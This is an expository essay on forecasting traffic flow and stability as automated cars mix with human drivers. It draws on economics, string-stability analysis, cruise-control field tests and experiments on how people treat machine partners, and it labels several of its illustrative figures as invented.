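A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Let ε be the strength of the prediction's influence, and let μ be the strength of the link between a known feature and the outcome when predictions have no influence. The stable model uses a link of μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the lowest loss uses μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, these are about 0.27 and 0.40. The more extreme prediction does better here because it makes the outcomes easier to predict. For losses that meet certain conditions, Perdomo and colleagues also bound the difference between the two models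 by an amount proportional to ε.

The theorem applies only loosely to a mixed population because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data. On a real road, the automated share rises, other companies update their cars, and people gain experience, so the first model might produce quite different data if the company redeployed it. ε is also generally unknown before deployment. In their simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but had to assume a formula for how loan applicants would react.

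### Half the cars on a lane

The same 2.0-second gap can show what a fitted model would leave out of a forecast of lane capacity. Suppose that half the cars are automated (p = 0.5), in random order. Capacity is again 3,600 divided by the mean time gap in seconds. Human drivers stay 1.6 seconds behind other human drivers, and automated cars stay 1.2 seconds behind any car. These numbers are also invented.

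A human driver follows another human driver in a quarter of the pairs of successive cars and follows an automated car in another quarter. In the remaining half, the follower is an automated car.

| What the model includes | Mean gap (seconds) | Vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No term for the automated share | 1.60 | 2,250 |
| A separate gap for each type of driver | 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.40 | 2,571 |
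| Also, people keep 2.0 seconds behind automated cars | 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.50 | 2,400 |
| Also, people close to 1.4 seconds behind other people | 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.45 | 2,483 |

The model that produced the figure of 2,250 was exactly right before the automated cars arrived. It has no term for the share of automated cars because that share had never varied. Adding a separate gap for automated cars accounts for the first-order difference, which is that they drive differently from people.

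The fall to 2,400 comes from a second-order difference, the way people behave in a new kind of encounter. The last row adds a third-order difference, a change in how people treat each other, perhaps because they now see short gaps all day and regard them as normal. Encounters between people don't involve automated cars, so a study of how people react to automated cars could miss this change.

### When past data are enough

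Lucas's critique changed how economists worked, but some thought the field had taken it too far. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, called it a "cautionary footnote" to the statistical analysis of public policy. He argued that governments rarely choose a new permanent rule. Most of their actions carry out a rule that is fixed or changes slowly, and a model fitted to earlier actions of the same sort can include people's reactions without explaining them. For example, to predict how a tax on peanuts will change their price, an economist needs to know how the price depends on the tax, but doesn't need to estimate supply and demand separately, even though both affect the price.

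By the same reasoning, someone with records of traffic at p = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 could forecast the capacity at 0.4 without any theory of trust in machines. Forecasting far beyond the recorded range is riskier. If people keep 2.0 seconds behind automated cars but do not change how they follow each other, the mean gap in the example is

1.6 − 0.4p²

At p = 0.1 the average gap is 1.596 seconds, and capacity has risen only from 2,250 to 2,256 cars per hour. A straight line through those two capacities gives 2,278 at p = 0.5, well short of the 2,400 that the lane would carry. Capacity barely rises at first because nearly every automated car has a person behind it, whose longer gap cancels out the car's shorter one. It rises faster later, as more of the automated cars follow each other.

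If the modeller had recorded which type of driver was following which, she could have found all three gaps (1.6, 2.0 and 1.2 seconds) in the same early data and correctly forecast 2,400 with a purely descriptive model. So a forecast can fail just because the modeller averaged over encounters she should have kept separate. But more detailed records would not have helped with the last row of the table if people start to follow each other more closely only after living among many automated cars.

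The share of automated cars in the data also has to vary independently of other things that affect road capacity. If companies introduce their cars first on wide roads in dry cities, the automated share will be high where capacity was already high. A relation fitted across cities would then be confluent in Haavelmo's sense, and would overstate the benefit of adding automated cars to a narrow road in a wet city.

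Later econometricians turned the disagreement into a question of size. One line of research calls a change in public policy modest if it does not noticeably alter people's beliefs about the rule the government is following. Many changes that the US Federal Reserve routinely considers proved modest, and a linear model could forecast their effects reliably. Other researchers have disagreed about whether fitted equations remained stable through larger changes in American monetary policy, and about whether the underlying rule changed at all. Lucas himself, writing with Thomas Sargent in 1981, accepted that whether a particular model captures stable causes is an empirical question. An increase in the automated share of traffic from 2 to 3 per cent would probably count as modest, but an increase from 2 to 50 per cent probably wouldn't. Evidence about interest rates cannot show at what share between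 3 and 50 per cent a fitted traffic model would begin to fail.

Some statistical relations are stable enough to use for prediction without knowing why they hold. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how the astronomer Edmond Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau, now Wrocław, in 1693 to estimate how likely people were to die at each age. He had no theory of why they died. His table gave a way to price life annuities, which pay a yearly sum until the buyer's death, and Breslau suited the purpose because few people moved in or out. The English king was then selling annuities at one price for all ages, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. That price would probably attract mostly young buyers. If so, forecasting the scheme's cost required more than a table of deaths, because the price affected who bought.

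Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, make a similar distinction in modern finance between exogenous risk, which analysts measure from past prices, and endogenous risk, which arises when market participants react to each other. In routine bank supervision, events are frequent and strategic reactions usually small, so treating risk as exogenous normally does little harm. In a crisis, everyone tries to protect themselves at once, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect the same assumption to be seriously misleading. Crisis data are also scarce, since a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. They base their argument on past crises and do not test AI in finance.

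### Explanatory models also need something stable

Replacing a fitted average with a theory does not remove the problem. Haavelmo acknowledged that autonomy is relative, because any set of basic relations might depend on a still more basic one. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, makes this complaint about the models Lucas's followers built in response to his critique. These models rest on supposedly deep parameters, such as tastes and the available technology, and assume that people correctly anticipate future prices. The post calls it astonishing that anyone could think this made the models invulnerable to the critique.

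Sims had a more practical objection to assuming that people understand the government's plans and respond in the best possible way. Assuming a perfect opponent is cautious in a contest where one side's loss is the other's gain, because a weaker opponent can only do worse. But a government does not gain when the public loses, so if people misunderstand its policy, the results may be much worse than the model predicted. A car company that assumed drivers understood its software perfectly would take the same risk.

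A theory can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose the true capacity of the lane is 2,400 vehicles an hour, because people do keep longer gaps behind automated cars but have not changed how they follow each other. The model with no term for the automated share is then 150 vehicles an hour too low, while the model with a separate gap for each type of driver is 171 too high. Adding a real cause makes the forecast slightly worse because the model still omits the longer gaps behind automated cars, which reduce capacity.

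Castañeda and Guerrero recommend replacing parameters that may shift with functions that should stay stable. In their model, how much public money an official diverts depends on how common corruption is among colleagues, so the amount can change as the norm does. In a traffic model, the gap a human driver keeps behind another human driver could depend on how many short gaps she sees around her, and so change with the share of automated cars. They concede that this works only if the social mechanism is reasonably constant. Someone would also have to measure how drivers respond to different numbers of short gaps, and a road without automated cars may have too few short gaps for that.

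## Building traffic forecasts from individual driving rules

Van Lint and Calvert tried to replace fixed parameters with functions of this kind in their simulated driver. In most traffic simulations, the modeller draws each driver's reaction time and preferred gap from a distribution at the start of the run, so drivers differ from one another but don't change during the run. Ossen and Hoogendoorn, whose measurements van Lint and Calvert cite, found wide variation between real drivers and also in the same driver over time.

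The alternative is to give the parameters an equation of their own:

rate of change of the parameters = h(current parameters, what the driver sees, surroundings)

A distribution of reaction times can make one driver in ten slow to react, but it can't make drivers react more slowly on the stretch of road where a crash distracts them. With a suitable function h, the simulation determines where and when reactions slow.

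### Demand, capacity and awareness

Van Lint and Calvert measure mental effort in units of a standard driver's capacity. A driver's saturation is the total demand of her tasks divided by her own capacity. Her awareness is how well she notices and understands what is around her and anticipates what will happen next.

In the worked example, drivers turn to look at a crash on the opposite carriageway. Following another car takes half of a standard driver's capacity when the cars are more than 3 seconds apart, and all of it when they are very close. Looking at the crash takes up to another 0.8 of that capacity. This extra demand builds over the 400 metres before the scene, stays at its maximum for 200 metres beyond it and fades over the next 200. Awareness stays at 1 while saturation is below 0.8, then falls linearly to 0.5 at a saturation of 2.

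A driver with plenty of room ahead therefore passes the crash with a saturation of 1.3 and an awareness of 0.79. The shortfall of 0.21 makes her misjudge the gap to the car ahead by 21 per cent and adds 0.21 × 2 = 0.42 seconds to her reaction time. If she is following closely, her saturation is 1.8, she misjudges the gap by 42 per cent, and she reacts 0.83 seconds later than usual. So the same crash affects her more in dense traffic, although nobody programmed that rule directly. She may also compensate by driving more slowly or keeping a longer gap, because in the psychological theory that van Lint and Calvert use, drivers try to keep risk acceptable.

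Van Lint and Calvert describe the shapes and numbers of these curves as arbitrary. They chose them to fit the tendencies they assumed, and had no empirical evidence that an overloaded driver misjudges gaps more. They also write that such models may predict that driving deteriorates without explaining why, so the framework is more descriptive than its psychological vocabulary suggests. It is still explanatory in the way a forecast needs, because a driver's behaviour can change with her circumstances.

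### One jam, several explanations

Van Lint and Calvert ran 72 scenarios of 15 minutes each on a simulated single-lane road 3 kilometres long, with a surge of traffic close to the road's capacity. In some scenarios, distraction only caused drivers to misjudge gaps or speeds. In others, it also slowed their reactions, or drivers compensated for it, or drivers differed in their capacities. Without any distraction, the vehicles spent a combined 456 minutes on the road.

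When half the drivers overestimated gaps and half underestimated them, the total rose only to 486 minutes. When everyone underestimated gaps, the total was 604 minutes, because drivers who think they are too close drop back, and those behind them have to brake. When drivers also underestimated speed differences, the total reached 660 minutes and stop-and-go waves formed.

Heavy congestion and stop-and-go waves also appeared in a scenario where drivers made no misjudgements and reacted as quickly as usual, but drove slower and left longer gaps to compensate for the distraction. Someone counting cars from a bridge would see a queue at the crash scene in either case.

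In traffic, several different mechanisms often reproduce the same data equally well, which modellers call equifinality. When a queue clears, for example, speeds and gaps recover along a different path from the one they followed as it formed. Saifuzzaman and colleagues explained this pattern by changes in how difficult drivers find their task. Van Lint and Calvert later reproduced a similar pattern by combining misjudged gaps, slower reactions and compensation.

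Equifinality, where different mechanisms produce the same traffic pattern, does little harm as long as conditions stay the same, but the mechanisms can give different forecasts for a mixed population. Suppose that a queue forms beside a crash, and that half the passing cars now have cruise control that measures the gap by radar. If the queue formed because drivers looking at the crash misjudged gaps, it should shrink, because the crash doesn't affect the radar's measurements. If it formed because drivers deliberately slowed down, they might lower the speed setting or switch the system off, and the queue would remain. Data from a road without automated cars fit both explanations, so fitting those data more closely can't show which forecast is right.

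Other kinds of data might show which mechanism is correct. A driving simulator or an instrumented car can record where drivers look and how quickly they react, and a road that already has some automated cars can show whether the queue shrinks. Because Van Lint and Calvert separate the layers, researchers can also test one human effect at a time on top of the same car-following formula. But in 2018 they considered fully verifying the framework "virtually impossible at the moment". Until someone does, a forecaster can run every mechanism that fits the data and report the range of results. If the results agree at the share of automated cars in question, the forecast doesn't depend on which mechanism is correct.

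The mechanisms differ more sharply in the crashes they produce. In one run, a driver who overestimated her gap and whose reaction time had risen above one second hit the car in front, and several drivers behind her then crashed too. A driver just ahead of them with similarly slow reactions had passed safely because he underestimated his gap and so kept more distance than he intended. Time to collision, a common measure of danger, gave little warning, because the first driver to crash had enough time to stop in principle. A model calibrated only on queues could therefore predict congestion well but be useless for predicting accidents.

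### Drivers who share control with their cars

Calvert and colleagues extended the framework to automated vehicles in 2020. Existing simulations can handle fully automated cars, but partly automated ones are harder to simulate because the driver supervises a system that does some of the driving and may have to take over.

The extension therefore concentrates on transitions of control between driver and car. A driver who chooses to take over has usually prepared for it, but one whose car demands it may not be ready. According to the earlier framework, a driver's awareness may fall when she has either too little or too much to do. Both could happen in a single trip, since a driver who has only been monitoring the car may suddenly have too much to do when the system hands back control.

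Calvert and colleagues tried the extended framework on two simulated cases of such transitions and judged the results plausible under their assumptions, which is much weaker than validation. They report a lack of quantitative evidence on driver psychology, how automated cars move, and how the two interact. They also concede that calibrating general driving patterns, without modelling the driver's mind, is often enough for ordinary forecasts.

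If control of a car can switch between the human driver and the automated system during a journey, the automated share of traffic, p, is no longer fixed. Systems that switch off in difficult conditions would lower p just as a jam forms.

### How a line of cars amplifies or absorbs a disturbance

Some traffic forecasts can be made without modelling drivers' psychology. A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. In an unstable line, light braking by one driver can bring traffic to a standstill many cars back, even without a crash, slip road or other visible cause. Whether a line is stable depends on how strongly each car reacts to the one ahead.

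Suppose that a car's acceleration depends on its gap s, on the leader's speed minus its own, d, and on its own speed v:

acceleration = f(s, d, v)

In steady traffic, d and the acceleration are both zero. After a small disturbance, the acceleration is approximately

f_s × (change in s) + f_d × (change in d) + f_v × (change in v)

Here f_s is the change in acceleration for each extra metre of gap, f_d is the change for each extra metre per second by which the leader is faster, and f_v, which is negative, is the change for each extra metre per second of the car's own speed. A modeller can get all three by differentiating a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model at the speed of interest.

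Now let the leader's speed rise and fall regularly around its average, with amplitude U₀ and frequency ω (2π divided by the period in seconds). The follower's speed does the same with amplitude U₁. The gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds. Differentiating the equation for acceleration once, and writing z = iω for each derivative with respect to time, gives

z²U₁ = f_s(U₀ − U₁) + z f_d(U₀ − U₁) + z f_v U₁

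Solving for the ratio G = U₁/U₀ and taking its squared size gives

|G|² = (f_s² + ω²f_d²) / ((f_s − ω²)² + ω²(f_d − f_v)²)

The disturbance shrinks when the denominator is larger than the numerator. The difference between them is ω²(ω² + 2F), where

F = f_v²/2 − f_d·f_v − f_s

If F is positive, every wave shrinks. If F is negative, waves with ω² below −2F grow, so the low-frequency waves are the dangerous ones. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition for a line of identical cars. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives the same condition in different symbols.

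In a mixed line, each car multiplies the disturbance by its own G, so the logarithms of |G| add up. For very slow waves, the logarithm of |G| is close to −ω²F/f_s². A mixed line therefore damps slow waves when the sum of F/f_s² over all cars is positive. This assumes that every driver reacts only to the car directly ahead.

The following values are invented.

| Type of car | f_s | f_v | f_d | F | F/f_s² |
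|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.625 |
| Smoothing controller | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 5.56 |
| Poor controller | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.195 | −2.17 |

Human drivers alone are string unstable. The waves that grow fastest have a period of about 20 seconds and gain 3.2 per cent from each car to the next, so a dip of 1 m/s becomes 1.9 m/s after 20 cars. One smoothing controller makes up for nearly nine people. The sum is positive if

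5.56p − 0.625(1 − p) > 0

which means an automated share of just over 10 per cent. The full formula gives 10.8 per cent, because waves with a period of about half a minute need slightly more damping than the slowest ones. With the poor controller, each additional automated car makes the sum more negative. No share of such cars helps, and every increase in the share makes the traffic less stable.

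This threshold is forecast entirely from the behaviour of individual cars. The forecast also shows why the share of automated cars is a poor predictor on its own. At 20 per cent of the cars on a road, one manufacturer's cars could remove the waves while another's made them worse.

The controllers also differ in how much road they use. In steady traffic, each extra metre per second of speed adds −f_v/f_s metres to the gap. This ratio is the time gap, which is 1.5 seconds for people, 2.7 for the smoothing controller and 1.0 for the poor one. At a share of 10.8 per cent, the smoothing controllers lengthen the average time gap to 1.63 seconds, which slightly lowers the number of cars the lane could carry if traffic were perfectly smooth. A forecast of capacity based only on time gaps, like the earlier tables, would make the poor controller look best. However, stability doesn't require a longer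 gap, since a controller that kept the human gap but reacted twice as strongly to speed differences (f_d = 0.4) would be just stable.

### What the linear analysis leaves out

The derivation holds only for small disturbances. It sets no limit on how hard cars can brake, and it ignores lane changes, although a long gap in front of a car with a smoothing controller encourages other drivers to move into it. It also keeps the parameters for human drivers fixed, though people may drive differently near automated cars.

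Delays from slow sensors or a slow engine response can make the smoothing controller amplify some traffic waves. If it receives its gap and speed difference 2 seconds late, its F falls from 0.50 to 0.02, so it hardly damps slow waves. It also amplifies waves with a period of about 14 seconds by 13 per cent per car.

A more basic problem is that the forecast may get the pattern of wave growth wrong. If every car multiplies a disturbance by the same factor, the waves grow faster and faster along the line. But *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in earlier experiments with human drivers, the waves grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Simulations with perfectly regular drivers also omit the random variation in human driving. In the team's own tests, the leading car kept a constant speed, so there was no initial disturbance to amplify,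 and the followers produced the waves themselves.

### One controlled car on a circular track

Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2008 that real drivers can create a jam on a road with no junctions or obstacles. They had 22 cars follow one another around a circular track. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, traffic began evenly and turned into a jam because of small fluctuations in how people drove.

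Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using a 260-metre circular track and one car that could control its own speed. The cars started evenly spaced. After a wave had appeared and continued for at least 45 seconds, the self-controlled car began to drive at a steady speed close to the average of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped off and closed the gap when that car stopped again.

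| Run | Cars | How the car chose its speed | Variation in speed (m/s) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | Controller, with a target set by the researchers | 3.31 to 0.64 | 1,827 to 2,085 |
| B | 21 | Trained human driver, with a target set by the researchers | 2.36 to 1.19 | 1,828 to 2,008 |
| C | 22 | Controller that estimated the average speed itself | 3.85 to 1.74 | 1,755 to 1,711 |

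The variation is the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds. In each row, the first figure comes from the period when the wave first appeared and the second from the best period with control. Fuel consumption fell by 42.5 per cent in run A, 22.1 per cent in run B and 28.1 per cent in run C. The number of cars per hour rose by 14.1 per cent in run A and 9.8 per cent in run B, but fell by 2.5 per cent in run C.

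Mathematical models had already predicted that a few vehicles could stabilise traffic, and Stern and colleagues had tuned their controllers in a simulation with a fitted human-driver model. So forecasts that start from individual rules succeeded here, at least in predicting the direction of the effect. A person with the right instructions also calmed the traffic, so the effect did not depend on automation. Choosing the right speed mattered more. In run A, the best target speed was 7.5 m/s, and a wave came back when the researchers raised it to 8 m/s, which was faster than the traffic could go.

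One controlled car in 21 is less than 5 per cent, about half the threshold in the linear example. The share is smaller because a car that holds a constant speed passes on none of its leader's movement as long as its gap is large enough, while the smoothing controller in the example always passes on part of it. For the constant-speed car, f_s and f_d in the formula are then zero, and so is G. On a ring, a single such car interrupts the wave each time the wave reaches it.

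A motorway would be less favourable than the track, where nobody could overtake or cut into the gap. The drivers also had instructions to catch up whenever a gap opened ahead of them, so that they wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. Each run lasted no more than ten minutes, at speeds below 30 km/h. Comparing the first wave with the best controlled period also gives a larger improvement than averaging over the whole controlled period would.

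### Seven cruise-control systems that people could buy

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows the car when the one ahead is too close. It was the first automation that many drivers used, and researchers forecast its effects on traffic well before they could measure them. In simulations that Korbmacher and colleagues review, Treiber and Helbing found that congestion almost disappeared if 20 per cent of cars had suitable controllers, and Davis found that the same share could suppress jams. In a study that Zheng and colleagues summarise, Kesting and colleagues eliminated congestion completely with 25 per cent. But in another simulation, VanderWerf and colleagues found that adaptive cruise control had only a small effect on capacity, and reduced it when more than 60 per cent of cars used it.

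Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They recorded over 1,200 miles of driving in which each car followed a leader through planned speed changes. They then fitted a formula with five parameters, including a delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following distances. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

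They checked this by having seven identical cars, with cruise control set to the shortest distance, follow a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. By the last car, the 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of 23 per cent per car. That car fell below the lowest speed at which its system worked, and the system handed control back to the driver. Calvert and colleagues wanted simulations to include this kind of transition, and here the traffic itself caused it.

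The test is also one of the few direct checks of a forecast of collective behaviour built from individual behaviour. The fitted formula reproduced the single car's speed with errors of less than 0.4 m/s in tests that the researchers had not used to fit it. A simulation of the whole line with this formula correctly predicted that the disturbance would grow. But the last simulated car slowed only to just under 34 mph, so the simulation failed to predict that the car's system would switch off and a driver would have to take over. Gunter and colleagues suggest that their fitted models may underestimate how unstable the real cars are.

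The sum F/f_s² describes only the slowest waves, so it can be a poor guide to how fast a disturbance grows. By their numbers, ignoring the delay, the sum for the car in the line test is −14 at the shortest following distance and −53 at the longest, which suggests much worse behaviour at the longest. But the disturbance in the simulated line grew far more slowly at the longest distance. Waves with periods below about 50 seconds shrink at that distance, so an ordinary dip in speed causes less disruption.

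### Why the early forecasts were too optimistic

The simulated controllers differed from the ones that manufacturers sold. They were often human car-following formulas with more favourable parameters. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, manufacturers prioritised comfort and smooth driving, which makes a system slow to respond. Makridis and colleagues measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in a Swedish test of five cars from four manufacturers. The delayed controller in the example above shows how much harm a lag that long can do.

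The experiments show that the cars that came to market did not have the well-designed controllers the forecast assumed. They do not refute the claim that such controllers could suppress jams if 20 per cent of cars had them, but that distinction would have mattered little to a regulator who had relied on the forecast. A forecast built from individual driving rules depends on an accurate description of the machines, and in this case testing a few cars on a track would have corrected that description.

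Ciuffo and colleagues found instability again in ten cars at a Hungarian proving ground in 2021. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with cruise control and automatic steering for almost 500 kilometres on public roads. Lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, and other drivers kept cutting in. OpenACC, a database of several such experiments, shows that longer following distances make the systems more stable. Milanés and Shladover found that four cars were string unstable with ordinary cruise control but stable with a connected version that exchanges data between cars by radio. Such connected systems are still rare.

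These results do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse than human driving would, because people are string unstable too. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers, and they caution that commercial systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do. Korbmacher and colleagues state that the systems often perform worse than people, citing an earlier study by Makridis and colleagues. That study found response times comparable to those of human drivers and predicted a negative effect from them, which is little support for a claim about whole lines of cars. Most of the cars in these tests are also several years old, and newer systems may respond faster.

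### Mixed lines and a motorway

In the eight-car line, identical automated cars followed one another, but early in deployment most automated cars will drive among human drivers. Zheng and colleagues studied this mix by spacing six programmable automated cars, each set to keep 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, evenly through lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles. Waves grew only slightly in the line of 7, and the automated cars still significantly limited their growth in the line of 10. The automated cars had no significant effect in the lines of 13 and 20, where they made up 46 and 30 per cent of the vehicles.

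On the circular track, automating less than 5 per cent of the cars had been enough to damp the waves. The automated cars' driving rules are an obvious possible cause of the contrast, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute it to a single cause. Stern's car held a steady speed and let its gap vary, while Zheng's cars tried to keep a constant time gap and so had to copy many of the speed changes of the cars ahead. Zheng and colleagues also found the conflict between stability and capacity seen in the linear example. As the share of automated cars fell, the waves grew larger, but more vehicles passed per hour.

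In the largest test, a research project called CIRCLES put 100 cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24, a motorway in Tennessee. The cars' controllers adjusted their speed to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Several of the project's researchers had also worked on the circular track and on the test of seven commercial systems. In 2025, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues published an analysis of one of the controllers, which they had trained by reinforcement learning. Korbmacher and colleagues report in their review that it improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves, but they don't quantify either effect.

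The 100 cars are a small part of the traffic on a busy motorway. If they made up 2 per cent of it, their share would be far below the threshold given by the invented values in the linear example, and the waves would still grow, but more slowly. After 50 cars, a dip of 1 m/s would reach 3.4 m/s instead of 4.8. On the track, Stern and colleagues could switch the controller off and watch the wave return within a few minutes. Motorway traffic changes from day to day with the weather, crashes and the number of people travelling, so researchers would need many days of data, or a very careful comparison, to distinguish a partial improvement from normal daily variation.

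## Modelling how people respond to machines

The stability threshold for a mixed line of cars relied on the assumption that people follow an automated car exactly as they follow each other. Without that assumption, a forecaster has to predict how people will treat machines that most of them have rarely encountered. Experimenters can put people and machines together long before the machines are common. Their results suggest that a model of human behaviour needs to represent what people believe a machine will do, whether they know they are facing one, how much they care about its payoff, and how all of this changes with experience.

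### What people expect a machine to do

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player should choose a lower number the more steps of reasoning she expects from the others, and perfectly logical players would all choose 0. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Those who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate, but both models chose 50.

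This mistake didn't stop the students from winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. A student who chose 23 would have brought the average down to 41 and the target to 27.3, much closer to her number than to theirs. She would have won without learning that her belief was wrong. A forecast that assumed people know the machines' policies would have misjudged what these students expected, and ordinary experience may not correct such mistaken beliefs.

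Everyone in the experiment faced the models after several rounds against other students, so some of the drop from 29 to 23 may be due to practice.

### Whether people know they are facing a machine

People often can't tell machines from other people. In the user study in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025), each participant competed for popularity with three people and four bots that imitated human play. Participants identified the others correctly 56.7 per cent of the time. The paper compares this with the 57.1 per cent that someone would score by calling everyone a bot. Labelling four of the seven as bots at random would average 51 per cent, so participants may have had a very slight ability to tell them apart, but over only eight games the difference means little.

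*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a machine's behaviour from the effect of knowing that it is a machine. Its 698 participants, recruited online, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting. Everyone played at least 50 rounds with the same partner, either another person or a learning program called S++. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

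People who played with the program cooperated 46 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who played with a person. But disclosing that the partner was a program reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled its advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third, even among people whose partners had behaved in the same way. This suggests that people judged the same actions less generously when they attributed them to a bot. Telling another 190 people beforehand that they would do better to treat the bot as a human had almost no effect.

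The effect of the label lasted for all 50 rounds. After people defected, S++ expected less from them and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so part of the lasting difference may come from the program's reaction to those defections. A model of human behaviour with a fixed penalty of ten points might reproduce the average in this experiment but still mispredict how people would respond to a program that kept offering to cooperate.

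Together, these experiments imply that predicting human behaviour requires both the automated share p and the share that people believe to be automated. A disclosure rule could quickly change what people believe even if the machines stayed the same.

### How much people care about a machine's payoff

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but cooperated less with the AI partners and felt less guilt about exploiting them.

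A formula by the economists Charness and Rabin can represent this. Someone who is ahead of her partner values an outcome at

utility = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × partner's payoff

where ρ is the weight she gives to the partner. In Anwar and Georgalos's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players receive 30 if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. If only one defects, she receives 37 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that two players meet once, and that a player who is behind cares only about her own payoff. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 30q to her and defecting is worth 37(1 − ρ)q + 17(1 − q). She cooperates if

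q > 17 / (10 + 37ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, she cooperates only if she is at least 81 per cent sure that her partner will too. With ρ = 0.1, she defects even if she is certain that her partner will cooperate. If she applies the weight of 0.3 to people and 0.1 to machines, she will treat them differently even though she expects the same behaviour from both.

Choices alone can't distinguish a low ρ from a low q, so an experimenter also has to ask people what they expect. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants met ten partners labelled as human or AI, and both predicted each partner's choice and made their own. The predictions distinguish participants who exploit a partner they expect to cooperate from those who defect because they expect defection and may only be protecting themselves.

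In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people cooperated 54.0 per cent of the time with supposed humans, 47.7 per cent with supposed language models and 47.5 per cent with supposed rule-based programs, although every partner was actually a program. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes this lower cooperation with machines, the "machine penalty", as a recurrent finding, but also cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced it.

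Conversation may matter even more. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated games against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or another person. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds without chat and in 84 per cent when they could chat with it once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds, about 8 percentage points more than with a human partner under the same conditions, but this difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

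There was no machine penalty when people could talk. But nobody in the experiment played against another person without chat, so the results don't show whether talking removed a penalty or there was no penalty in the first place.

### What changes with experience

Participants in the 2019 experiment had only one partner, so they could not compare humans with bots. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 975 participants in all, in which people chose partners in small groups of humans and bots run by a language model. The bots behaved better than the humans, but when their identity was hidden, people did not choose them more often and credited humans with some of the bots' good behaviour. Disclosing which partners were bots made people avoid them at first, but the bots gradually outcompeted the humans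 as people learned how each kind of partner behaved.

A forecast based on the first few rounds would have got the direction wrong. The chance to compare partners plausibly explains why the prejudice faded here and not in the 2019 experiment, but the machines and games also differed.

Some models of learning use a rule of the form

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

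where the learning rate α is the fraction of each surprise that a person takes into account. It can be different for good and bad surprises. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, fitted a reinforcement-learning model to a repeated trust game, in which a player decides how much to invest in a partner who may not return anything. People trusted humans and AI equally at the start. As the game went on, they invested more in the AI, were readier to try again after a loss, and had a lower learning rate for bad outcomes.

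Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out 80 per cent confident in any partner, and that α after a bad outcome is 0.3 when the partner is a person and 0.1 when it is a machine. After three betrayals in a row, her confidence is 27 per cent in the person and 58 per cent in the machine. If people generally react like this, they will rely on a faulty machine for longer than on a faulty colleague. That is doubtful, because *When Trust Collides* reports that its participants were more tolerant in restoring trust with supposed humans (0.44 on its scale) than with supposed language models (0.36).

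### Driving near automated cars

Drivers have no conversation with the car ahead and rarely meet it twice, so results from these games may not apply to them.

In *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Reddy (2025) measured drivers' responses in driving simulators and a controlled field test. Much of the work concerns a driver on a side road deciding whether the gap between two cars on the main road is large enough to pull into. In one simulator experiment, Reddy varied how defensively the automated cars drove and whether drivers could recognise them as automated.

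| Automated cars drive | Drivers can't recognise them | Drivers recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| More defensively | Drivers accept larger gaps | Drivers accept smaller gaps |
| Less defensively | Drivers accept smaller gaps | Drivers accept larger gaps |

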